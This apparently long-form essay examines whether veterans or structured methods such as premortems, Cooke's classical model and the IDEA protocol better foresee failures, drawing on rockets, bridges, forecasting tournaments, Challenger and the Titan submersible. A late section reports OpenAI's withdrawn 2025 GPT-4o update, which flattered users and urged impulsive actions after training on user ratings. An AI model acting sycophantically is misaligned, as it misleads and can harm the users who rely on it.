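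EFCOG's review does not report which of the 425 risks materialised, or whether anything went wrong that wasn't in the registers. Both are needed to judge foresight, and a site that has kept its registers for eight years could probably work them out, at least for finished projects.

### What people do with the list

Listing failure modes prevents failures only if somebody changes the plan. In one of the few experiments that measured performance as well as opinions, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They used a short premortem for half the exercises and the usual military method of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. The researchers counted real failures, but we can't tell from the results whether the cadets had predicted the particular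 fouls they avoided.

Results outside the military are less encouraging. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, who spent a year developing a video game. Each team did a premortem early on and listed, on average, 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many teams foresaw that their game would be too complex, and most thought of ways to deal with such problems, but surprisingly few revised their plans to make the game simpler.

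In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) suggest a reason people may not act. Across four studies, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or American football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some imagined doing badly and listed the reasons, while others imagined doing well or imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. Another group did none of these exercises.

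The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were also more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results. A review team with the same habit would list budget cuts and uncooperative regulators and leave out its own mistakes. These participants worked alone on personal goals, though. Colleagues reading out their reasons in turn might be quicker to point out something a teammate could fix.

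Positive planning may help too. In *Tackling upcoming projects*, Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses its expectations, the result it wants, what could help or hinder it, and a plan of action. They had 119 teams of three solve as many puzzles as possible in a fixed time, and the results favoured the teams that had held this discussion first. The other teams had no preview, so the benefit could have come from any planning conversation. In a preview, unlike a premortem, people talk from the start and focus mainly on success.

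None of these trials compared premortems of the same plan by experienced and inexperienced people. Veinott's participants were students and Gallop's were professionals, but they judged different plans and the researchers measured different things. Testing whether method matters more than seniority would take four groups, with veterans and newcomers each split between a premortem and an ordinary review. Researchers would then have to track which of the listed failures occurred. The trials suggest that a premortem improves on brainstorming, but they didn't test whether it helps an organisation more than ten extra years of experience would.

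### Cooke's classical model

Once a team has listed possible failures, someone has to estimate how likely each one is. A veteran may say 1% and a newcomer 20%. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for combining such estimates, called the classical model, which ignores rank and weights experts by how well they answer test questions.

The test questions, called seed questions, come from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For a storage tank, the analyst might ask how many of the 200 valves inspected at a certain plant last year were stuck. Experts answer with a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true number has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

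If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 such questions should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once. The table compares this pattern with invented results for two reviewers.

| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
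|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Newcomer | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Veteran | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the expected pattern by bad luck. To calculate it, the analyst takes the share of answers in each of the four columns (s) and the share expected there (p), and works out

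2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions. For a well-calibrated expert, this quantity follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, from which the analyst reads off the probability. It comes to 1.8 for the newcomer and 20.4 for the veteran. The veteran's ranges were much too narrow, since half of the true answers fell outside them when only a tenth should have.

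An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. In this example, the newcomer's calibration score is more than 4,000 times the veteran's. Ranges don't differ nearly enough in width to offset that, so the newcomer's opinion would decide the combined estimate, though the veteran's could have decided it if the two had answered differently.

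Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies that analysts had carried out for clients between 2006 and 2015. When they scored the combined judgments on the same seed questions used to set the weights, performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 studies. Reusing the questions favors performance weighting, so they also set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the results on the remaining 20%. Performance weighting then did better in 26 studies, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

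Performance weighting did better than equal weighting on new questions because its ranges were narrower, but its calibration was somewhat worse. This matters for safety, where a confident range that leaves out the truth can do more harm than a vague one that includes it. The tests also rely on seed questions, which have known answers, because the quantities clients want to know usually stay unknown for years. A new technology offers few such questions, so the analyst has to borrow them from neighbouring fields and hope that people who do well on questions about valves, for example, will also do well on questions about the technology replacing them.

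Cooke's model fits the case for track records as much as the case for method. It does choose between people, but by their scores.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) focuses more on improving everyone's estimate than on finding the best estimator. Burgman and several colleagues developed it from the kind of workshop described earlier, in which participants' average accuracy improved after discussion.

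First, each person privately researches the question and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They also state how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names. People discuss their evidence and how they interpreted the question, but they don't have to agree. Everyone then privately makes a second estimate, and the analyst combines these, often by simple averaging.

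If a veteran puts the chance of failure at 1% and a newcomer puts it at 20%, the newcomer in an ordinary meeting would probably hear the veteran's figure first and move towards it. Under the IDEA protocol, the newcomer writes down 20% before the discussion, and nobody in the discussion knows whose figure is whose. The two may also find that the veteran was estimating failures per use and the newcomer failures per year, in which case they didn't disagree.

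In a study published in 2018, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues tested the protocol by asking 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to predict 14 future measurements there. The participants worked in eight groups, and the researchers scored their predictions when the results came in. The groups' combined judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round of estimates was better than the first. Some of that improvement may come from having a second try.

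Neither procedure helps with a failure mode that the questions don't cover. An analyst writes the questions before the experts estimate the answers, so if nobody asks about an empty control room, even perfectly calibrated experts will leave it out.

### What somebody in the room has to know

Those who value experience reply that a method can only draw out what somebody in the room knows. The premortem on the military software succeeded because one person knew about the laptops in the field and others had already written a faster algorithm. If nobody had known these things, the group would have listed other reasons for failure. Klein himself recommends the exercise because it protects dissenters "who are knowledgeable about the undertaking".

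In *Quality Control Elements and Auditor Fraud Risk Assessment*, Raslan, Hegazy and Eldawla report an experiment with auditors in Egypt. Experience seemed to affect how the auditors assessed fraud risk, but direction and supervision by the firm did not. Supervision is very different from a premortem, so the experiment is only weak evidence on whether a better way of asking could compensate for inexperience.

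The reply also fits what we know about recognition. Telling people that the project has failed is a poor cue because it doesn't indicate how it failed, and they may respond with the failures they know best. More specific prompts can help. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which suggests techniques for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, describes the fishbone method. A team draws an unwanted event as the head of a fish and adds a bone for each broad type of cause, such as equipment, people or management, then looks for specific causes along each bone. The team works backwards from failure, as in a premortem, but what it finds depends on the categories it chooses. As the mechanics with the pruned fault tree showed, people easily overlook whatever has no branch.

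But the people with the knowledge a premortem needs may not be senior. For example, the person who knows that operators mute the overfill alarm at night is probably an operator. Dickinson describes a premortem on cybersecurity risks in which people with no background in information technology contributed readily, though we can't tell from this how good their contributions were.

Sometimes no one person knows enough to foresee a failure. One engineer may know that the alarm and the shut-off valve share a sensor, and a technician may know that this sensor sticks in cold weather. Neither fact is alarming on its own, and in a meeting where the veteran does most of the talking, they may never both come up. In such a case, a method that gets both people to speak can reveal a failure that neither knew about, but both still have to be there.

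An organisation could find out how much of a premortem's value comes from its veterans. Participants separately write down their reasons for the imagined failure, so the exercise produces a dated record of who foresaw what. Teams usually merge the sheets into one list and discard the originals. If they kept the sheets, with names attached and hidden from the manager until the project ended, they could check after a few years who had listed the failures that happened.

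## Whether experience carries over to a new technology

Suppose the veteran spent those twenty years at petrol depots and must now review a liquid hydrogen tank. Some of the veteran's knowledge still applies, because valves still stick and operators still mute alarms that go off too often. But hydrogen can leak through joints that hold petrol, and a reviewer who judges those joints by the old standard will pass them.

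Some argue that experience carries over because new systems consist largely of old parts and the people who build them repeat old mistakes. Others argue that veterans apply rules that worked on earlier systems and don't notice when those rules no longer fit a new one. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the question is whether cues learned on the old technology stay valid on the new one.

### First flights of new rockets

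Rockets offer unusually clear evidence because both established companies and newcomers build new ones, and a launch's success or failure is soon obvious. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) examines launches worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Operators who had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while developers who already had at least one rocket with an estimated failure rate of 33% or less failed in 5 of 18. If experience made no difference, a gap this wide would occur only about 3% of the time.

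Other counts use different definitions. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) includes every mission failure, even those that left a working satellite in a poor orbit. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018) counts only American rockets from experienced developers, and treats an old rocket with a new engine or upper stage as new. The FAA's draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis* covers new rockets from new operators.

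| Flights of new rockets | Failures by newcomers | Failures by experienced developers |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guide, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 (73%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| The Space Review, first flights, 1980–2002 | 73% | 33% |
| The Space Review, second flights, 1980–2002 | 57% | 38% |
| Cross and Vesely, first two flights, 1980–2017 | – | 15 of 151 (10%) |
| FAA circular, first two flights | 19 of 67 (28%) | – |

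Newcomers did worse than experienced companies on first flights and, by a smaller margin, on second flights. On their third launches, newcomers failed 33% of the time, no more often than experienced companies did on their first. The Space Review attributes this as much to weak firms going out of business as to learning.

Experience seems to protect less against failure the more a rocket differs from its predecessors. Many of Cross and Vesely's "new" rockets were variants of the Atlas, Delta or Titan, and experienced developers in that set failed 10% of the time, compared with 28% in the FAA's earlier figures. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different countries and years.

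The draft circular supports the same conclusion. It divides new operators into three groups, according to whether they had ever built a rocket and whether the engine was brand new. The highest-risk group failed in 10 of 14 flights. The others failed in 4 of 27 and 5 of 26, which the FAA considers too close to tell apart. The highest-risk group probably consists of operators building their first rocket around a brand-new engine. If so, inexperience raised the risk of failure mainly when the hardware was also new. The circular also advises analysts to count a developer's experience only if it comes from vehicles of a similar scale that used similar technologies, so years of building launch rockets don't count towards a craft that has to survive re-entry.

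Failing less often does not show an ability to foresee failures, and the record of foreseeing them is poor. Cross and Vesely, both from NASA, report that standard risk assessments have greatly underestimated the failure rates of new rockets. The assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after tests and early accidents have exposed the design errors and faulty installation. An average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once its design has matured. In Cross and Vesely's worked example, the probability of failure falls from 13.4% on the first flight to 1.3% after ten flights without a failure.

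The best argument that experience carries over to a new technology is that different failures often share root causes. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2018) find that the immediate causes of launch failures are usually unique, but a limited number of root causes recur. In a later memo, Williams and colleagues identify those root causes as mainly faulty human interactions rather than unreliable components. A veteran who can't predict which part will fail may still know that rushed teams skip the tests that would have found the fault.

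That knowledge is useful for deciding how much to trust a project, but it is too general to be a list of failure modes. "Poor communication" fits almost any accident afterwards, and nobody can reinforce it beforehand. Nor has knowing about the old mistakes put an end to them. David Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, put the failure rate of orbital launches at above 5%, with no significant improvement in fifty years. (New rockets keep joining the count, which holds the average up.)

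### What launch organisations learn from failure

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai asked whether launch organisations improve more through their failures or their successes. They reviewed more than 4,600 launches by nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail later than those without. After a year, organisations kept an estimated 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. These percentages come from a decay term in the statistical model, not from tests of what engineers remembered.

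University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives the example of two space shuttles. A piece of insulation broke off Atlantis during a launch in 2002, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. When the same problem destroyed Columbia a few months later, investigators recommended 29 changes. If Madsen and Desai are right that organisations learn more from failure, a veteran of an organisation with no failures may have learned little that applies to a new technology.

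Studies of this kind, though, usually relate each outcome to the numbers of earlier successes and earlier failures. Bennett and Snyder show in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that this method can produce "learning from failure" in data that contain no learning.

The launches an organisation makes after its second failure, up to and including its third, are by definition a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within that group, the failure always comes when the organisation has the most past successes, so the regression makes past successes look dangerous. The same happens in every such group except the last. Because the counts of past successes and past failures both rise over time, the model can match the overall failure rate only by making past failures look protective.

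Bennett and Snyder ran the regression on 1,000 simulated events that each had a 1% chance of failing, regardless of what had happened before. In their example, each earlier failure seemed to lower the chance of another by three percentage points. The result was statistically significant, even though a 1% chance cannot fall by three points.

They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that use a similar model, but they didn't reanalyse the launches, and they accept that extra control variables may weaken the effect. When they applied a method without this flaw to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. The launch finding could still be true, but until somebody reanalyses the data with a sounder model, the 89% and 34% figures are weak evidence.

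All the rocket figures also describe organisations, not individuals. An experienced company has test stands, suppliers and written procedures as well as experienced engineers, and a first-time company can hire people who have launched dozens of rockets elsewhere. The FAA's guide lists team members' work experience as a separate factor, but says there may be too few launches to analyse it. So we don't know whether the most experienced engineer at either kind of company would be the one to predict which part will fail.

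### Bridges that outgrew their rules

The best-known evidence against experienced engineers' foresight comes from bridges. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published *Structural accidents and their causes*, a study of 143 accidents. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, they noticed that a handful of these were collapses of major bridges of well-established types, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and around 1970, with a different type each time. In early examples of each type, some factor had hardly mattered. It became decisive as engineers built longer or lighter bridges, but they kept following accepted rules that did not properly account for it.

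The engineer Henry Petroski, who developed the idea, goes through the cases in American Scientist (2004). The earliest was the Dee Bridge, an English railway bridge with cast-iron beams and wrought-iron trussing. Robert Stephenson, one of the most eminent engineers in Britain, designed it. The government's inspector disliked this kind of design but passed the bridge in 1846, more or less because so many others like it had apparently worked. Those bridges all had shorter spans, since the Dee Bridge was the longest of its type. It fell in 1847.

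The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 is the clearest example of a leading designer not foreseeing a failure. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a light, elegant suspension bridge. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge in New York, and was less than half as wide relative to its length. A wind of 42 miles an hour shook the bridge to pieces. The investigators found that Moisseiff had followed the accepted practice of the day.

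In the nineteenth century John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that the wind had wrecked and stiffened his own with trusses and diagonal cables. The trusses and cables worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind, decided that the cables were redundant and left them out. Petroski told Salon (2012) that the Tacoma bridge might still be standing if the designers of the 1930s had remembered Roebling's lessons. Those designers also had more recent warnings, since several other new suspension bridges were moving in the wind, and the oscillations of the Thousand Islands Bridge were potentially destructive.

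Both sides can cite this case. Moisseiff's generation knew mostly bridges that had stood, which gave them little evidence about a danger none of those bridges had met. Roebling knew bridges that had fallen, and a reviewer with his experience would probably have objected to Moisseiff's deck. The problem was therefore more that the profession had lost the useful part of its experience than that experience failed to carry over. Sibly and Walker thought such a loss took about thirty years, from one generation of engineers to the next.

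The Quebec Bridge is a less clear example. Theodore Cooper was its consulting engineer and in practice its chief engineer. Its 1,800-foot main span would have made it the longest cantilever bridge in the world, almost 100 feet longer than the one over the Firth of Forth. It collapsed during construction in 1907 with 86 workers on it, and 11 survived. The compression members, which were much larger than those in ordinary bridges, had buckled. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* recounts how a reporter for Engineering News questioned the judgment behind their design a week after the collapse.

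A royal commission found that the people in charge had been disorganised and had shown too little respect for the size of the structure. Cooper never visited the site. Peter Szlapka, the principal design engineer, did visit, but he had no field experience and couldn't interpret the warning signs. Neither Cooper's eminence nor Szlapka's fresh perspective prevented the collapse, but someone with long field experience might have done so if they had been on site.

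### How much of the bridge pattern is selection?

The gaps between the collapses are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years, but this regularity could come from selection, because Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to choose from. If those happened over the 130 years before their paper, there was more than one a year on average, and anyone starting from the Dee Bridge could almost certainly have picked out a chain with gaps of 28 to 33 years.

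Sibly and Walker limited their choice to established designs that failed because of some new kind of behaviour. If one accident in ten fits this description and such accidents happen at random times, the chance of finding the chain is roughly 10%. A chain with gaps of 20 or 25 years would have looked just as striking. Sibly and Walker themselves offered the timing as a point for discussion, not as a serious observation.

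Petroski tested the pattern with a prediction, but it is very hard to prove wrong because the type of bridge, the date and the meaning of "failure" can all change. In 1993 he predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck, would fail catastrophically around 2000. By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had done so, and Petroski instead counted two footbridges that had not fallen, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. After a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range", but he later ruled out that collapse because the cause was undersized steel plates and not a new kind of behaviour. His candidate for 2030 is again the cable-stayed bridge.

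The footbridges are better evidence for the mechanism than for the timetable. According to an article from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), their designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not the sideways force. Once a bridge starts to sway, people fall into step to keep their balance, which makes it sway more. Before the Solferino bridge opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal this kind of problem, but it appeared only on opening day. Crowds had already made road bridges swing sideways in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge engineers generally treated those cases as anomalies.

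A list of disasters also leaves out designs that engineers successfully extended well beyond earlier examples, and the cable-stayed bridge may be one of them. Through the 1990s, engineers built longer and longer cable-stayed bridges, noticed the cables vibrating and fitted devices to reduce the vibration. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, the cables swung by as much as four feet. Engineers tried a damper on one cable, saw that it stayed much steadier than its neighbours, and then fitted dampers to the hundreds of others. Petroski worried that such repairs were making the profession confident about a problem it didn't fully understand. Still, these experienced engineers were working beyond their precedents, and they noticed the warnings and acted on them. Measuring how often veterans miss such problems would require counting the extended designs that succeeded as well as those that failed.

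Bridges also fail for ordinary reasons. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge failure cases* includes an overpass that fell onto a Canadian motorway. Investigators blamed missing reinforcement and poor waterproofing. Veterans already have, from earlier work, the knowledge a reviewer needs to catch such faults.

### Fixation and the outsider's advantage

Experiments can show more directly whether knowing an old design narrows people's thinking. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students and professional engineers problems such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup. Only some of them saw a flawed example design. Those who saw the example used more of its features in their own designs, including ones that the instructions ruled out, such as a straw in the cup. This happened with both students and professionals.

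Jansson and Smith measured how closely people's designs resembled an example they had just been shown. They didn't compare engineers with different amounts of experience or ask anyone to find the flaws. One precedent can narrow a search, much as Klein's fire officer first thought of the standard harness in the highway sign case, but that doesn't show that twenty years of precedents narrow it more. Someone who knows a hundred coffee cups may be less attached to any one of them than someone who has seen a single drawing is to that drawing.

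Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied people from outside the field. Companies had posted 166 scientific problems from their laboratories online and offered prizes for solutions, and more than 12,000 scientists took an interest. The further a solver's own field was from that of the problem, the more likely they were to supply the winning solution. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani link to women's position on the margins of the scientific establishment.

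This is evidence that a different background can help with a hard technical problem, but it overstates outsiders' advantage for two reasons. The companies' own specialists had the first chance to solve the problems, so those that suited insiders were less likely to reach the website. And outsiders entered only if they thought they had an answer. A company that posts a problem online needs just one good idea from thousands of people, whereas a safety organisation that adds one outsider to a review gets only what that person knows. These outsiders were also trained scientists, experienced in other fields. In the hydrogen example, they are closer to a metallurgist who has never seen a fuel depot than to the newcomer who has worked at one for two years.

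### Scored forecasts of new technology

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts of AI progress against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

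So a good general track record mattered less here than knowledge of the field. The superforecasters had built their record mostly on geopolitical questions, and it didn't carry over well to AI. But the experts could be badly wrong too. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

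Progress was fast throughout those 18 months, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would have scored well, whether or not they understood why. A 2022 forecasting tournament offers a way to check this because it also covered other technologies. The participants were 169 superforecasters and specialists in various fields, and 38 of the questions now have answers. On four AI questions, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

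On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI as well as these climate technologies, and over the full set of questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore be ordinary enthusiasm for their own field, in a period when optimistic forecasts about AI happened to be more accurate.

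Participants in these comparisons did not have to predict how a system would fail. Someone could correctly predict the year in which an AI system will win a gold medal in mathematics without knowing which of its safeguards will stop working. Tournament participants did estimate long-term risks, including those from AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared these estimates with their scores on the short-term questions. The correlations were all close to zero, so the participants who had been most accurate about progress were about as worried as the rest.

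## What accident investigations show about who foresaw the failure

Tournaments mostly score predictions of progress. For evidence about predictions of failure, people usually turn to accident reports, and many conclude, as the last of the four positions holds, that somebody nearly always knew and those in charge didn't listen. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer traces this view to Barry Turner, who studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings preceded all of them. Turner called such disasters "failures of foresight", and most later researchers have tried to explain why organisations miss or ignore the warnings.

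If Turner is right, an organisation already employs somebody who knows about the danger, and its problem is to find that person and listen, rather than to choose between a veteran and a newcomer. To test this against particular accidents, we need to know who predicted the failure, how experienced they were, how specific the prediction was, and who overruled it and why.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had learned the previous afternoon that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to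 launch below 53°F.

The engineers warned of a specific failure mode. Roger Boisjoly described his explanation to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident. He had said that cold hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it, so the first ring takes longer to move into place. The joint has a good chance of sealing in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but a worse one after that, and by then the second ring may not seal either. Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. According to the Online Ethics Center, he had also sent a memo to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, six months earlier.

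But when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do it with. His main evidence was the 53°F flight, after which he had found jet-black grease between the rings. Somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly correctly replied that much more had got past on the colder flight, but two flights are weak evidence for a trend.

George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering at NASA's Marshall center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, argued that the data gave no new reason to stop flying. Thiokol's team then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice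 president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, approved the launch.

The managers had technical grounds. They could not show a clear link between temperature and damage, and in tests a ring had sealed even with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Lund also testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the joint would fail, and they couldn't.

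The disagreement was between experienced people who understood engineering, and the ones with higher rank prevailed. Lund and Hardy both held senior engineering posts, and Boisjoly mentioned having worked at a lot of companies. A premortem can protect staff who are reluctant to speak up, but Boisjoly and Thompson had already said everything they had to say.

The most senior officials who decided to launch never heard the objection. In 1982 NASA had classified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After more damage in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. The senior officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers either. The Commission thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this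 reading of Challenger as a predictable accident has dominated discussion ever since.

### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

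Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and 0.025% under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The accident is therefore strong evidence for the engineers' estimate over the managers'. The 24 safe flights before it could not have settled the argument, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss.

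But the engineers did not all agree. For the shuttle's main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engine best, and the other engineers' estimates were at least thirty times higher than theirs. Feynman also gathered at least some of these opinions after the explosion, when few engineers would have wanted to sound confident.

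The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, came close to the engineers' estimate of the whole shuttle's failure rate by counting past rocket failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. Anyone with a list of old launches could have made that estimate, but predicting which part would fail and why took someone like Boisjoly, who had examined the used joints himself.

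### The Titan submersible

The submersible Titan carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, almost 4,000 metres down. Its operator, OceanGate, had glued a carbon-fibre hull to titanium ends. The hull collapsed on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, had inspected the vessel more than five years earlier. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes what followed. On 18 January 2018, Lochridge submitted a list of 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and asked OceanGate not to use the vessel in trials until it had dealt with them. In a two-hour meeting the next day, he argued for more tests of the hull. OceanGate fired him on 23 January, citing an impasse over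 the hull. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which had a backlog and never began to investigate. OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December.

More than 20 other professionals in the industry signed a letter in 2018 urging Rush to follow established practice. The most specific warning came from the owner of another submersible, who rode in the Titan in April 2019 and heard noises like gunshots. The owner suggested in an email to Rush that one area of the hull had a flaw and was getting worse. Less than six weeks later, an OceanGate pilot found a crack that turned out to be about four feet long.

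Rush had drawn the opposite conclusion from the vessel's successes. After he took it to 3,939 metres alone in December 2018, OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated the hull. The company also relied on acoustic sensors to detect damage, although a project engineer from the University of Washington testified that the system was not designed to predict a sudden collapse during a dive.

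Of these cases, the Titan gives the strongest support for trusting veterans. Their long experience with ordinary submersibles had taught them how to test a hull, and that knowledge also applied to a new material. Lochridge pointed out, for instance, that other manufacturers pressure-test a hull before they build the rest of the vessel or put anyone inside.

Even so, the warnings are hard to score as right or wrong. Lochridge warned about the Titan's first hull, which took people below 3,700 metres and brought them back before it cracked. OceanGate then built a second hull, which imploded. A forecast that somebody would die in the first hull would therefore have been wrong. It would have been correct to forecast that OceanGate's approach to testing would eventually kill someone, but that is too general to identify which part an engineer should fix.

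At the Coast Guard's hearing in 2024, Lochridge said "I knew that hull would fail", according to The Jerusalem Post, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that he called an accident inevitable. His inspection report is better evidence of what he foresaw, because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. He was also more cautious in the report, where he listed things to fix and did not say that the hull was bound to fail.

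### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of how it released a sycophantic model. Before each release, people whom OpenAI describes as experienced model designers spend time talking to the new model. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers didn't explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The tests it did have looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released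 the model on the basis of those results, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy. People often enjoy agreement, so a sycophantic model should do well when a company asks users whether they like it. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so user approval helped cause the fault and then helped the model pass the trial.

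Like the fire officer in the oddly quiet house, the testers felt that something was wrong but didn't know what. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when the metrics look good. How well that works will depend on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since the previous May, and it doesn't say in its account how many of the others had felt off to somebody.

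Most of the people who gave these warnings had direct contact with what failed. Boisjoly had handled the used joints, Lochridge had inspected the vessel, and OpenAI's testers had talked to the model. At the Quebec Bridge, by contrast, the engineer in charge never visited the site. The people who gave the warnings were also experienced, but so were some of the people who overruled them. I think these cases modestly support asking whoever has handled the system most recently, rather than whoever has the most years of experience.

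### A failure that nobody foresaw?

Downer argues that some accidents have no warnings that anyone could have recognised. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. The pilots landed the plane, but the escaping air had swept a flight attendant out of the cabin.

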